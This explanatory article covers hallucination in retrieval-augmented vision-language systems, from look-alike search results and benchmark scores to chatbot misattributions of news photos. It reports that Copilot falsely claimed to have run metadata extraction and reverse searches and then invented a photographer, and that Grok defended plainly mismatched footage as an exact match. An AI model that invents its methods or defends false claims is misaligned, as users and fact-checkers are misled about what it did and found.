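# How retrieval-augmented vision-language systems hallucinate when retrieved evidence does not match the photo

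## How a system searches for a photo before it answers

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to ask questions about things they photograph, such as a building, a plant or a product. Often the photo doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. For example, a picture of a church doesn't show what year the church was finished, so the model has to get the year from somewhere else.

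A model can answer from parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without a search. The name refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge is limited to what the training data covers, and it is thin on obscure subjects. Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Ask in Any Modality*, a survey of the field, attribute both outdated answers and hallucinations to reliance on static training data. "Hallucination" has several meanings in the literature. Here it means an answer stated as fact that is wrong about the photo or about the entity in it, which is the particular building, species, product or person that the question concerns.

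A retrieval-augmented system searches for images or text related to the photo and gives the results, known as the evidence, to the model before it answers. This lets the model answer questions about things its training hardly covered, but it can also cause new errors. If the search returns a page about a different church, the system may give that church's date for the one in the photo.

### From photo to prompt

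In an invented example, a traveller photographs a small wooden church in a mountain village and asks, "When was it built?" This picture is the query photo. The system can search a collection of encyclopedia articles, each with an image. The village church has no article, but a larger church two valleys away does. Both churches have dark timber walls and a shingled dome. The article gives 1764 as the year the larger church was completed.

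The system first runs the photo through an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, and the encoder is trained so that the embeddings of similar items lie close together. These lists are long. *Semantic Recall for Vector Search* (Kuffo, Tsakalidou and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a text encoder that produces 3,072 numbers per document. CLIP-family encoders, the usual choice for photo search, learn from captioned images and place images and text in one shared space, so a photo can lie close to a sentence. The system's builders embed every image in the collection ahead of time and store the results in an index.

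The search itself is arithmetic. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where the top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. The result is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Suppose, to keep the sums small, that an embedding had only two numbers. Let the village church be (0.6, 0.8), the church two valleys away (0.8, 0.6) and a barn (1, 0), each of length 1. The two churches then score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against each other, while the village church and the barn score 0.6. The system sorts the collection by score and keeps the k highest items, where k is a number its builders chose. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ground Then Rank*, describe a typical set-up that keeps 20 articles from a collection that may hold millions.

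Matching images with images is only one way to do this. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Fix Before Search*, list four others:

- The system can compare the photo's embedding directly with embeddings of texts.
- A captioning model can describe the photo in words, after which an ordinary text search takes over.
- The system can combine the photo and the question into one query and look for similar pairs of image and text.
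- It can pass the photo to a commercial service such as Google Lens, which searches the web for similar pictures and returns their descriptions.

Many systems then rerank the search results, reordering them by a second, closer comparison that would be too slow for the whole collection but is practical for twenty candidates. *mRAG* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that some rerankers score each candidate separately, while others compare candidates two at a time or put the whole list in order at once. Order matters partly because models make more use of what comes early in a long input and tend to neglect the middle.

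Finally, software puts the remaining text, and in some systems the images, into the prompt (the input the model reads) along with the photo and the question. The model writes its answer from all of this. In the invented example, the prompt contains a photo of one church and a passage about another, and the model answers "1764".

That passage would rank high in any reranking that compares text with the question, because it gives the construction date of a wooden church, which is what the traveller wants to know. Ma, Wu and colleagues separate finding the right entity from finding the passage in its article that bears on the question, two tasks that a single ranking step tends to mix. They argue that mixing them often yields "textually relevant but entity-incorrect contexts". Repetition can make this worse. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLIMB* that ranking by similarity tends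 to fill the list with near-duplicate passages. Several passages that all give 1764 may then look like agreement among independent sources when they are all about the same irrelevant subject.

### Why the nearest item can be the wrong one

A top-k search scores every item in the index and keeps the k highest, whether those scores are 0.96 or 0.3. If the article on the village church is missing, the next most similar item takes its place in the results. Kuffo and colleagues, writing about text search, say that such a search measures "mathematical proximity rather than semantic relevance". When a query has few relevant items, irrelevant ones make up the rest of its nearest neighbours.

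The obvious fix is to admit only items that score above a threshold, as in the general scheme that Abootorabi and colleagues describe. *Energy Constrained Hierarchical Underwater Monitoring via Local Multi-Agent RAG* (2026) describes a system for identifying marine animals that also rejects low-scoring matches, because similarity in the embedding space is not enough to identify an animal. A threshold helps only with weak matches. Set at 0.8, it would keep the barn out of the traveller's results but still admit the church that scores 0.96.

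Raising the threshold does not solve this, because visual similarity does not reliably show whether two pictures are of the same thing. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that one entity can look very different across viewpoints, periods and styles of picture, while distinct entities can look nearly identical. If the collection did hold an article on the village church, illustrated with an old photograph taken from behind, in snow, that picture might score 0.7 against the traveller's. No single threshold would then admit the right church and exclude the wrong one.

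Zhang, Zeng and colleagues note that blur, rotation or clutter in the query photo shifts its embedding away from the correct item, and if the system searches by caption, the caption may be wrong. For example, if a tour bus half hides a church in the photo, the system may well retrieve pages about buses.

### Forms of visual mismatch

A visual mismatch occurs when the evidence shows or describes something other than what the query photo shows. The church two valleys away is a look-alike, a different entity whose images resemble the query photo. Evidence can also cover the right kind of thing at the wrong level of generality, such as an article on a plant family when the question is about one species. It can come from a different scene that fits the same description. Text can also contradict what is visible, for instance by describing a red door as green.

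A text-based reranker has limited ability to tell look-alikes apart, because written descriptions capture the visual differences between them poorly. *MMAgent-R2* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses wooden churches as its example, where the distinguishing details are the tiers of the roofs and the arrangement of the domes.

A system can retrieve evidence at the wrong level, such as a genus instead of a species, because reference works have entries at many levels. *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* (2023) uses Wikipedia as its catalogue of things a photo might show and relies on the question to identify which one the user means. For example, "What is the model of the car?" and "What is the species of the tree?" can both be asked about the same picture. Evidence at the wrong level can still be true. *Neural Catalog* (2025) reports that in species recognition, the retrieved text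 is often about the right genus, but species within a genus share so many attributes that the text doesn't settle which one the photo shows. A flowering season that holds for most of a genus may be wrong for the plant in the photo.

*A Glance Is All You Need* (Jain, Barkur and colleagues, 2026) treats a caption as a lossy channel from image to language. A caption ŷ of an image v leaves an uncertainty H(v | ŷ) about which image it describes, and this uncertainty is large when the caption is coarse. The paper's example, "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp", is true of many photos. So is "wooden church with a dome, mountains behind", and a system that searches with that description has already lost the details that distinguish the village church.

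The photo alone can refute the retrieved text only when the two contradict each other outright. In the other forms of mismatch, the text may be entirely accurate about its own subject. Checking whether the 1764 article is reliable would not help the traveller, because the article is reliable but is about another church.

This differs from ordinary object hallucination, which needs no retrieval. According to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), that term originally referred to captions that mention objects absent from the image, and later work widened it to attributes and relations. For example, a model might add a bell tower to the village church without any search. Two standard tests for this are CHAIR, which counts the objects in a caption that are not in the image, and POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object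 is present. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) observes that neither test varies the retrieved text, so a system could do well on both and still date the village church to 1764.

### Where the answer goes wrong

The traveller's wrong date has three causes: the search returned the wrong article, the model's answer followed that article rather than the photo, and the system answered when it could have declined. Fixing one may not fix the others.

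The usual measure of the search is recall@k, the share of queries for which the correct item is among the first k results. If the correct article appears in the first five results for 70 of 100 photos, recall@5 is 70%. "Correct" can be strict: Ma, Wu and colleagues count an article only if its web address matches that of the target page. Recall@k can only rise or stay level as k grows, but a success at k = 20 may put nineteen wrong articles in front of the model along with the right one. (Kuffo and colleagues use "recall" in another sense, for the share of true nearest neighbours that a faster, approximate search manages to find. A search can be perfect by that standard and still return the wrong church.)

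When a photo shows several objects that a question could be about, a system has to locate them, decide which one the question refers to and tell it from its neighbours before it searches (Ma, Rayeed and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*). A search that matches the picture as a whole cannot use a description such as "the fish on the left".

Even when the wrong article is in the prompt, the photo may give reasons to doubt it. The photo shows no date to compare with 1764, but if the article describes a three-tiered roof and the photo shows a single tier, the two conflict. Retrieved texts often mention visible features such as colours and shapes, and *CC-VQA* (Hong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the photo to check them. A disagreement between the evidence and either the photo or the model's parametric knowledge is called a knowledge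 conflict. *CC-VQA* uses the term mainly for conflicts with parametric knowledge, and describes how a model may be misled by bad evidence or may ignore good evidence and repeat what it learned in training.

A model is sometimes right to follow the text over the photo. Basavaraj and Chandel argue that it should trust a clear document over a photo too blurred to make out, but should not trust a document over a clear photo when the document merely asserts the opposite. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) makes a related point, that a model may follow a passage either because the passage is the stronger evidence or because the model gives text too much weight. Counting how often a model follows the text cannot separate these explanations.

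To exclude search errors, researchers use a correct-evidence condition, a test run in which they give the model the right document or image. Basavaraj and Chandel call this a "gold document", and Ma, Rayeed and colleagues call it "oracle evidence". Any remaining errors must come from reading or reasoning, provided that the document contains the answer, which the test's makers have to verify. But a high score in this condition can overstate the model's ability. A model that copied any date it found in the prompt would answer correctly when given the right article, and would answer "1764" when given the wrong one.

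The system must then decide whether to answer or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Since the collection held nothing on the village church, no reranking or closer reading could have found the year there, and unless the model had the date from training, it should have replied that it could not identify the building. Abstaining differs from rejecting a search result, after which a system may search again. A system can also give a less specific answer. When the evidence for a species is too weak but the candidates agree on a genus or family, the marine system in *Energy Constrained Hierarchical Underwater Monitoring via Local Multi-Agent RAG* keeps the broader label. Similarly, a system could tell the traveller something true about wooden churches of the region without giving a year. Whether a developer has reason to build in such caution depends partly on the scoring. Plain accuracy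 gives a refusal and a wrong date the same zero, while a truthfulness score averages 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so a wrong date lowers the score more than a refusal does.

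## Chatbots asked where a news photo came from: the 2025 Tow Center test

Fact-checkers ask what a news photo shows and when it dates from, much as the traveller asked about the church. In the summer of 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, put such questions to commercial chatbots. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports the results for seven models from six products. ChatGPT accounts for two of the models, because the testers first used OpenAI's o4-mini-high and then reran the tests on GPT-5 Thinking after its release in early August. The other five products were Perplexity, Grok (from Elon Musk's company xAI), Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

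The testers gave each model ten photos by photojournalists from prominent agencies, all showing the kind of news events that attract misinformation. They asked whether each photo was real, where and when it was taken, and what its source was. All ten had appeared in the press, so a fact-checker could find a credited copy by running a reverse image search and following the links.

An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right location, date and photographer. Of 280 answers, 14 (5%) did. GPT-5 answered correctly just over a quarter of the time. If the seven models answered equal numbers of queries, each answered 40, or four per photo. GPT-5 would then account for about 11 of the 14 correct answers, and the other six models together would have about three correct out of 240.

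This is a strict standard. The models did best on location, then date, then photographer, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to how often a chatbot names the wrong country. It better reflects how often a chatbot found the published picture, because a photographer's name rarely appears in the photo and usually has to come from a credit line.

### Searching with a description

A reverse image search tool such as TinEye computes a digital fingerprint from a picture's colours, shapes and textures, then looks for matching fingerprints in its database. According to CJR, the chatbots mostly seemed to describe the photo in words instead, turn the description into search queries, and refine the queries until they arrived at an answer. A search done this way can't use visual details that the description leaves out.

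This approach can still work, as it did for the only one of the ten photos that Perplexity got right. The picture, by Alberto Saiz of the Associated Press (AP), shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia on 30 October 2024. Perplexity's Pro Search noted a number plate in the Spanish format, stucco buildings with stone or brick trim, and muddy brown water. It used these clues to identify the Valencia floods and the correct date, then found Saiz by searching for photographers who had covered the floods. The clues happened to point to a single, heavily reported event.

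The method failed on Sergey Ponomarev's New York Times photo of a wrecked house in Azgour, Morocco, taken after the September 2023 earthquake. ChatGPT, running o4-mini-high in Deep Research mode (a setting for longer, multi-step searches), attributed it to the early weeks of the war in Ukraine. CJR prints the photo beside an AP picture of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv and explains that the description "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both.

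On this account, the error came when the model treated a photo that fitted the description as the photo it had started from, although a person comparing the two would see different rooms. The description was accurate for the Moroccan house, and a kitchen in Kharkiv with a fallen ceiling was a reasonable search result for those words. The source of the Kharkiv photo was presumably accurate about Kharkiv.

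The two kitchens did not have to look much alike, because a search by caption can rank a photo high just for fitting the caption. In a search that compares image embeddings, a wrong result has to resemble the query photo to rank high, as the church two valleys away did. Reranking the results against the caption would not have helped, because the Kharkiv picture matches it as well as the right one does.

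CJR partly inferred its explanation from what the chatbots displayed about their searches, and the same article warns that chatbots' descriptions of their methods are unreliable. GPT-5's results give the explanation some support. The model occasionally seemed to run a true reverse image search and returned links to pages that contained the photo, and CJR attributes part of GPT-5's better score to this. But GPT-5 was also a newer model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search method.

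A fingerprint search cannot match a photo that has never been published, so reasoning from visible clues may be the only option. CJR cites a test by the investigative group Bellingcat in which three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high) beat Google Lens at working out where photos were taken. Most of the models the Tow Center tested could also read out-of-focus text in a picture of a Los Angeles protest, which gave them the exact location.

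### Errors that began elsewhere

Grok's Deep Research mode also received the Valencia photo and picked up many of the clues that Perplexity had used. It also read the words "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt and took them as a sign of the location. That left Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy, and Grok settled on floods in Venice, Italy, because the other clues looked European. It had read the shirt correctly but gave the words far too much weight before it searched. Any reports of Venetian floods it then retrieved would be mismatched evidence, but they would result from the mistake rather than cause it, so a better search engine would not have corrected it.

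GPT-5 labeled a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, though mismatched evidence played no part in the error. Its answer gave two reasons: a "thorough reverse search did not find this exact image", and so striking a scene would have appeared in the press if it were real. A failed search is weak evidence that a picture is fake if the search often misses real photos. Suppose, with invented figures, that it misses 80% of real photos and never finds a match for a fake. A failed search then multiplies the odds that the picture is fake by only 1/0.8, or 1.25, which is too little to justify calling it fake. The model should have replied that it could not find the source.

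Every model in the test called at least one of the real photos AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. Chatbots also mistake AI-generated images for real photos. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) describes how Google's AI Mode authenticated a picture made by Google's own image generator.

Copilot had no evidence, not even mismatched evidence, for its answer about a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar. It said it had extracted the file's metadata, run the picture through three reverse image search engines and consulted US copyright records. The upload was a screenshot with no such metadata. Copilot concluded that a John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025.

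A fifth error probably came from parametric knowledge. Most of the models correctly placed a photo of Pope Leo XIV in the Vatican but identified him as Pope Francis or Benedict XVI, and so gave the wrong date and photographer. CJR suggests this may be because there are far more pictures of earlier popes, but cannot confirm it.

Among these five, the kitchen is the only clear case of mismatched evidence, and the Venice answer is a partial one. Readers can't tell from the total of 14 correct answers in 280 how many failures began with a wrong search result. A correct-evidence condition, in which o4-mini-high received the page with Ponomarev's photo and credit, would have helped separate those failures from the rest.

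Ten photos is also a very small sample. Queries about the same photo are not independent, so one unusually easy or obscure picture can shift a model's score by up to a tenth. The results describe the products as they were in August 2025.

Deep Research and similar modes produced more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones, while models without Deep Research were more likely to decline or express doubt. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found the same trade-off that month when it tried to identify people in video stills. Google Lens often declined, showing a notice that results for people were limited. Google's AI Mode answered more often, but misidentified the television anchor Jorge Ramos as Anderson Cooper.

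### Gaza photos that Grok placed in Yemen and Iraq

Grok answers questions publicly under posts on the social network X, so its errors are easy to see. On 2 August 2025 Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, took a picture in Gaza City of Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old, in her mother's arms. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025), in *Grok, is that Gaza?*, report that Grok said the photo showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old, in Yemen in October 2018. Grok eventually acknowledged the error after users objected, but repeated it the next day. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also answered "Yemen" when AFP gave it the photo.

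The German broadcaster DW's *Fact check* (2025) documents two similar cases from the preceding days. Grok dated an AP photo of a girl begging for food in Gaza to August 2014 and placed it near Sinjar, Iraq. It also attributed pictures of a malnourished Gazan child to a Yemeni hospital in 2016. A Google reverse image search traced the first photo to AP.

In all three cases Grok misidentified a current scene as part of an older crisis that had produced similar pictures. This is consistent with a search that returned look-alikes, but the cause is not known. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technology ethics whom AFP interviewed, said of such tools, "We don't know exactly why they give this or that reply". He pointed out that correcting a chatbot changes neither its training data nor its later tuning, so an error that came from parametric knowledge could return the next day.

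Le Chat's matching answer does not settle the question. The two models may have learned the same association in training, or Le Chat may have found pages that repeated Grok's answer, which had spread widely online by then. Choosing between these explanations would require a record of what each system retrieved.

### The Minab footage and other cases from 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, follows Grok's answers about one video of the aftermath. Grok first attributed the video to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. In answers to other users, it attributed the video to a 2021 attack in Kabul, and later the same day it correctly identified the scene as Minab for some users.

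When a user asked for proof of the Peshawar answer, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC report whose footage looked nothing like the video. When told this, Grok replied that the crowds, the smoke and a silver car "all match exactly". Grok produced the link only after it had answered, so the NBC report may be a later justification rather than the source of the error.

Grok made a similar error with video of fires burning in drainage canals along a Tehran street. *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, a March 2026 report by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, describes how Grok attributed the clip to a 2017 wildfire beside a Los Angeles freeway. When users supplied the 2017 footage for comparison, Grok still said that the two matched. Grok could then compare the two scenes without relying on search, but it either did not do so or did it badly.

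The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026), by ASL19, the organisation behind the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, reports that Grok called an AI-generated video of falling missiles real footage of strikes on Israel when a user asked in English, but linked it to Gaza when a user asked in Arabic. Grok also said that pictures of freshly dug graves in Minab were from Jakarta, and explained the same pictures differently in other replies. Alex Mahadevan, director of the media-literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question.

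### The right picture with the wrong caption

Better image matching would not have prevented some of these errors. Google Lens matches images directly and sometimes shows an AI-written overview above its results. In *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes using Lens to search for stills from misleading videos. For at least ten clips, the overview was wrong or failed to recognise fake footage, and in four it repeated the false claim that had circulated with the clip. One overview placed a crowd on the beach at Dover, though the video appears to show a beach in Goa, India.

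Google told Full Fact that the search results were at fault, because web pages and posts can pair a genuine visual match with false text. If so, the system found the right picture, but its caption described Dover when the photo showed somewhere else.

Grok made this kind of error in March 2026, when an X post presented video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as the result of a strike on Tel Aviv. According to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), Grok repeated the false location. RTÉ reports that Grok later said the video showed a 2024 residential fire, still in Tel Aviv.

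The Glasgow clip appears again in a longer exercise that Full Fact (2026) began that February. Full Fact sent questions about online claims to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through their APIs, and counted 39 major errors of all kinds in five months. Both ChatGPT and Grok got the Glasgow clip wrong, and Grok also attributed a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia to Tel Aviv. The prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image files. A model that could not open the footage would have had little but the post's text to go on, so its error would not be evidence of how it compares images. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date.

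Grok has also cited sound evidence many times. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 560 Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh by the ceasefire of 8 April, in 17 languages, many of them about Minab. The count includes replies whether or not they were correct. The report also refers to earlier research in which Grok was more accurate when it had access to relevant fact-checks. A fact-check describes what a disputed picture shows and where it came from, so a system that searches by description has a fair chance of finding the fact-check. The system may still answer incorrectly, as Full Fact's models did when they repeated some false claims even after it had published articles correcting them.

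## Questions from smart glasses: the CRAG-MM benchmark

Only the companies could see what their chatbots retrieved for the Tow Center's photos, so the causes of most of those errors remain uncertain. A benchmark can narrow them down by giving every system the same collection to search. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a benchmark, which Meta built for questions people might ask through smart glasses and also used for the KDD Cup 2025 competition. The benchmark has 6,462 single questions, 1,956 longer conversations and 7,943 photos.

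About four in five of the photos show the view of someone wearing camera glasses. These cameras have a wide angle, so the object the wearer asks about is often small, off-centre or partly hidden. A wearer might look at a Volkswagen Tiguan and ask "how much is this vehicle?", or look at a clothes dryer and ask whether it would work in Europe.

### A collection with look-alikes added

The image collection holds 68,000 images of 26,000 entities, with facts about the entities, such as a building's architect and number of floors. Meta's team started with images of entities that appear in the questions. For each image, they added up to 30 similar-looking images of other entities, then more images of those other entities. They then removed the query photos, so a fingerprint search, which could have matched the Tow Center's published photos, would not work here. A system that receives a photo of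 a Tiguan has to match it with pictures of other Tiguans, and pictures of similar cars can displace them in the results.

The collection covers 93.4% of the entities in the questions, but a CLIP search with the whole photo finds the right one for only 51.9%. Out of 100 questions, about 7 concern an entity missing from the collection. For about 41 more, the search misses an entry that is there. When Wang and colleagues cropped the photos by hand to show only the object, the search found 58.0%, so background clutter explains only about 6 of those 41 misses. The rest probably come from look-alikes and from differences in angle, light and distance, though they do not measure these causes separately.

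A second collection, of 800,000 web pages, also includes deliberate mismatches. For a question about the Tiguan, for example, the team also searched for pages about a similar car, the Toyota RAV4. They estimate that the top 50 web results contain the necessary facts for 88.6% of questions, which suggests that the search to identify the object is the harder of the two.

### The truthfulness score

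CRAG-MM uses the truthfulness score, which is the average over all questions when a right answer counts 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The score is multiplied by 100 here, so it equals the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

In September 2025 the team put the questions to three commercial models with web search switched on. GPT-5 was right on 62.7% of the single questions, abstained on 6.8% and was wrong on 30.5%, so its score is

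62.7 × 1 + 6.8 × 0 + 30.5 × (−1) = 32.2.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 58.2%, abstained on 3.1% and was wrong on 38.7%, for a score of 19.5. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 45.7%, abstained on 5.8% and was wrong on 48.5%, for a score of −2.8, which is lower than the 0 a system would get by refusing every question. All three used their own search tools instead of Meta's collections, so these results do not show how they would handle the added look-alikes.

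Under this score, an answer with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is positive only when p is above one half, so a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. All three models were prompted to reply "I don't know" when unsure, but they rarely did.

The smaller GPT-5 Mini, searching Meta's collections, scored 31.5, almost the same as GPT-5, but with fewer right answers (48.7% of questions) and fewer wrong ones (17.2%). GPT-5's extra right answers may be worth the extra errors for a tourist asking about a church, but probably not for someone asking whether a snack contains nuts.

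The conversations contain simpler questions. Wang and colleagues end a conversation after two failures in a row, assuming a real user would give up, and count the remaining turns as unanswered. GPT-5 scored 45.0 on this part, Gemini 30.1 and Claude 28.6. Even so, 26.9% of GPT-5's conversations ended early.

GPT-4o marks all these answers. Its average accuracy was 99.1% when the team compared its marks with human ones, partly because it recognised every abstention. It marked 9.2% of the correct answers wrong and 8.3% of the wrong answers correct. If the same error rates applied to GPT-5's answers, about 27% of them would actually be wrong, not the 30.5% that GPT-4o marked wrong.

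### What search changed

Wang and colleagues also tested nine models with no search, with image search alone, and with image search plus web search. For image search, they used the whole photo, kept up to 30 results with a similarity above 0.75, and put the names of the retrieved entities and facts about them into the prompt. For web search, a small Llama model first rewrote the question to name the object, for example turning "who wrote this book" into "who wrote The Martian". The table gives results for four of the models, in per cent, with the truthfulness score in the last column.

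| Model | Search | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | none | 37.4 | 43.7 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| | image | 39.3 | 43.9 | 16.8 | 22.5 |
| | image and web | 48.7 | 34.1 | 17.2 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 36.6 | 38.0 | 25.4 | 11.2 |
| | image | 37.9 | 36.8 | 25.3 | 12.6 |
| | image and web | 49.9 | 22.6 | 27.5 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | none | 28.2 | 39.1 | 32.8 | −4.6 |
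| | image | 13.5 | 71.0 | 15.6 | −2.1 |
| | image and web | 30.1 | 50.1 | 19.8 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | 30.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | −9.3 |
| | image | 24.5 | 21.5 | 54.0 | −29.5 |
| | image and web | 30.7 | 0.9 | 68.4 | −37.7 |

Image search alone helped GPT-5 Mini slightly. Its wrong answers fell from 19.0% to 16.8%, and its right answers rose by about two percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results hardly changed.

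Llama 3.2 90B, one of Meta's own models, behaved very differently. Its right answers fell from 28.2% to 13.5%, while its abstentions rose from 39.1% to 71.0%. It must have declined or got wrong many questions that it had answered correctly from parametric knowledge. Poor evidence can therefore produce refusals as well as hallucinations. The model's truthfulness score still rose slightly because its wrong answers fell more than its right ones. Four other models with downloadable weights also abstained more and were right less often. Llama 4 Maverick's abstentions, for instance, rose from 11.0% to 52.5%.

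The evidence had the opposite effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its wrong answers rose from 40.2% to 54.0%, and it abstained less. One would expect this from a model that often mistakes facts about a look-alike for facts about the subject of the photo, as in the example of the church and the year 1764.

The prompt may explain some of these changes. With image search, it also included an instruction to use a retrieved fact only if the model was confident that it concerned "the exact same entity". This warning, the irrelevant results, or both may have made Llama more cautious. A run with the same warning and the correct entity's facts would have helped to separate these explanations.

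Adding web search to image search raised the share of both right and wrong answers for all nine models. For GPT-5 Mini, right answers rose by 9.4 percentage points and wrong answers by only 0.4. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, right answers rose by 6.2 points and wrong answers by 14.4, and the model almost stopped abstaining. Web search also depends on the earlier step that rewrites the question. If the rewritten question names a RAV4 when the photo shows a Tiguan, the search can return pages that answer that question but give the price of the wrong car.

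### Poor photos and obscure subjects

The team deliberately took about 15% of the glasses photos in poor conditions, such as low light, blur, rotation, or an object that was obstructed or partly outside the frame. The commercial systems' truthfulness scores dropped by up to 46% on these photos. Low light and obstructed views were the hardest, with best scores of 20 and 24. Scores also dropped by up to 37% when the systems had to recognise an object by its appearance, without any text. Image search did not reliably help with poor photos. In the simple set-ups, its effect ranged from an 11% loss to a 10% gain, depending on the fault.

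The systems also did worse on less popular entities. These are harder to recognise and less information about them exists, so either could explain a low score. *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition by itself, asking models to name the object in the photo and comparing the results with the number of views of its Wikipedia page. Models working from parametric knowledge did better on popular entities, with a rank correlation of 0.31. For image search the correlation was only 0.05. Image search needs just a few good pictures of an object, however obscure, so it could help models most with obscure objects, provided it returns the right one.

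### Which step failed

A wrong answer scores −1 whether the search returned the wrong car, the model misjudged the photo, or the model misread a page about the right car. A response that reaches the right answer can also contain a factual error. *PixSearch* (Kim, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether the car in a photo appeared in the film *Pretty Woman*. The system identified the car as a Toyota RAV4, dated its launch to 1994 and the film to 1989, and correctly answered no, although the film came out in 1990.

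Oh and colleagues separate the steps by giving the model the correct result of an earlier step. For 1,149 of the CRAG-MM questions, they drew a box around the object, recorded its name, and wrote a version of the question that needs no photo, such as "Is the Lexus GX 470 sold in South America?" Misidentifying the car cannot explain a model's failure on this version.

Without search, adding the name to the question raised GPT-5's accuracy from 48.9% to 59.6%, removing about a fifth of its errors. With text search, adding the name raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.3%. The gain was larger with search (16.6 points, compared with 10.7), which makes sense because a search for "is this sold in South America" has little chance of finding the right page.

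The best system that had to start from the photo reached 62.2%, about 11 points below GPT-5's result with the object's name and text search. That gap is roughly the accuracy lost by having to identify the object. The 26.7% of questions that GPT-5 failed even with the name and text search must reflect other problems, such as missing pages, misreading, faulty reasoning or grading mistakes. Oh and colleagues conclude that retrieval and reasoning cause more errors than identification does. They report only accuracy, not how many of the failures were hallucinations. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model in these 2026 tests.

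### Checking one claim at a time

Claim-level checkers look for the source of an error by splitting a finished answer into separate statements and comparing each one with the evidence. *RAG-Check* (Mortaheb, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2025) lists three points where a false statement can arise: the search may select irrelevant images, a vision-language model may describe a retrieved image wrongly, or the model that writes the answer may add something false.

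They trained one model to rate how relevant each retrieved image is to the question, and another to rate whether each statement agrees with the retrieved images. In their example, a user asks whether beer or Coca-Cola is more popular with pizza. The system retrieves five photos and writes three statements. The checker sets one aside as opinion and scores the other two. Low relevance scores suggest that the search failed. If relevance is high but a statement scores low, the error came later, either in describing the images or in writing the answer. The scores can't distinguish between these two because the checker compares the final statement directly with the original images.

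RAG-Check's correctness ratings matched human judgements of the statements 91% of the time. In a separate test, its correctness model recognised 94.0% of true statements but only 80.6% of false ones. The relevance model scored 0.879 on a measure that rewards ranking images in the order people prefer, while CLIP similarity scored 0.689. The relevance model is also about 35 times slower than CLIP. A follow-up, *Re-ranking the Context for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), reduces this delay by applying the model only to CLIP's top 20 results, though retrieval is still 1.55 times slower.

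*MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) presents MM-RAGChecker, which checks claims against a mix of images and text. A model compares each claim with up to three retrieved images and three passages and decides whether each item supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A claim counts as supported if any item supports it, even if another contradicts it. Ji does not report how often these labels agree with human ones, and warns that they can differ from expert judgement. Automatic labels of this general kind can be fairly reliable. On *ClinHallu* (2026), a medical reasoning benchmark, a judge model agreed with human annotators on 89.7% to 91.7% of the labels for the stage at which an error occurred.

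Ji also inspected 50 wrong answers by hand. In 40% of them, the system had retrieved the right image or chart but misread or ignored it. In another 30%, it found part of the evidence but failed to combine the pieces. The rest were simple reasoning mistakes or failed searches. Many of these questions concern charts and documents, so the proportions may differ for photos of cars and churches.

Neither checker is designed to catch the traveller's error. MM-RAGChecker would accept the claim that the church dates from 1764 because the article on the larger church supports it. RAG-Check rates evidence against a written question, and "When was it built?" does not identify the church. Mortaheb and colleagues tested RAG-Check on text questions about everyday scenes, with no query photo. To find a visual mismatch, a checker would have to compare the evidence with the photo as well as the answer.

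### Correcting the photo before the search

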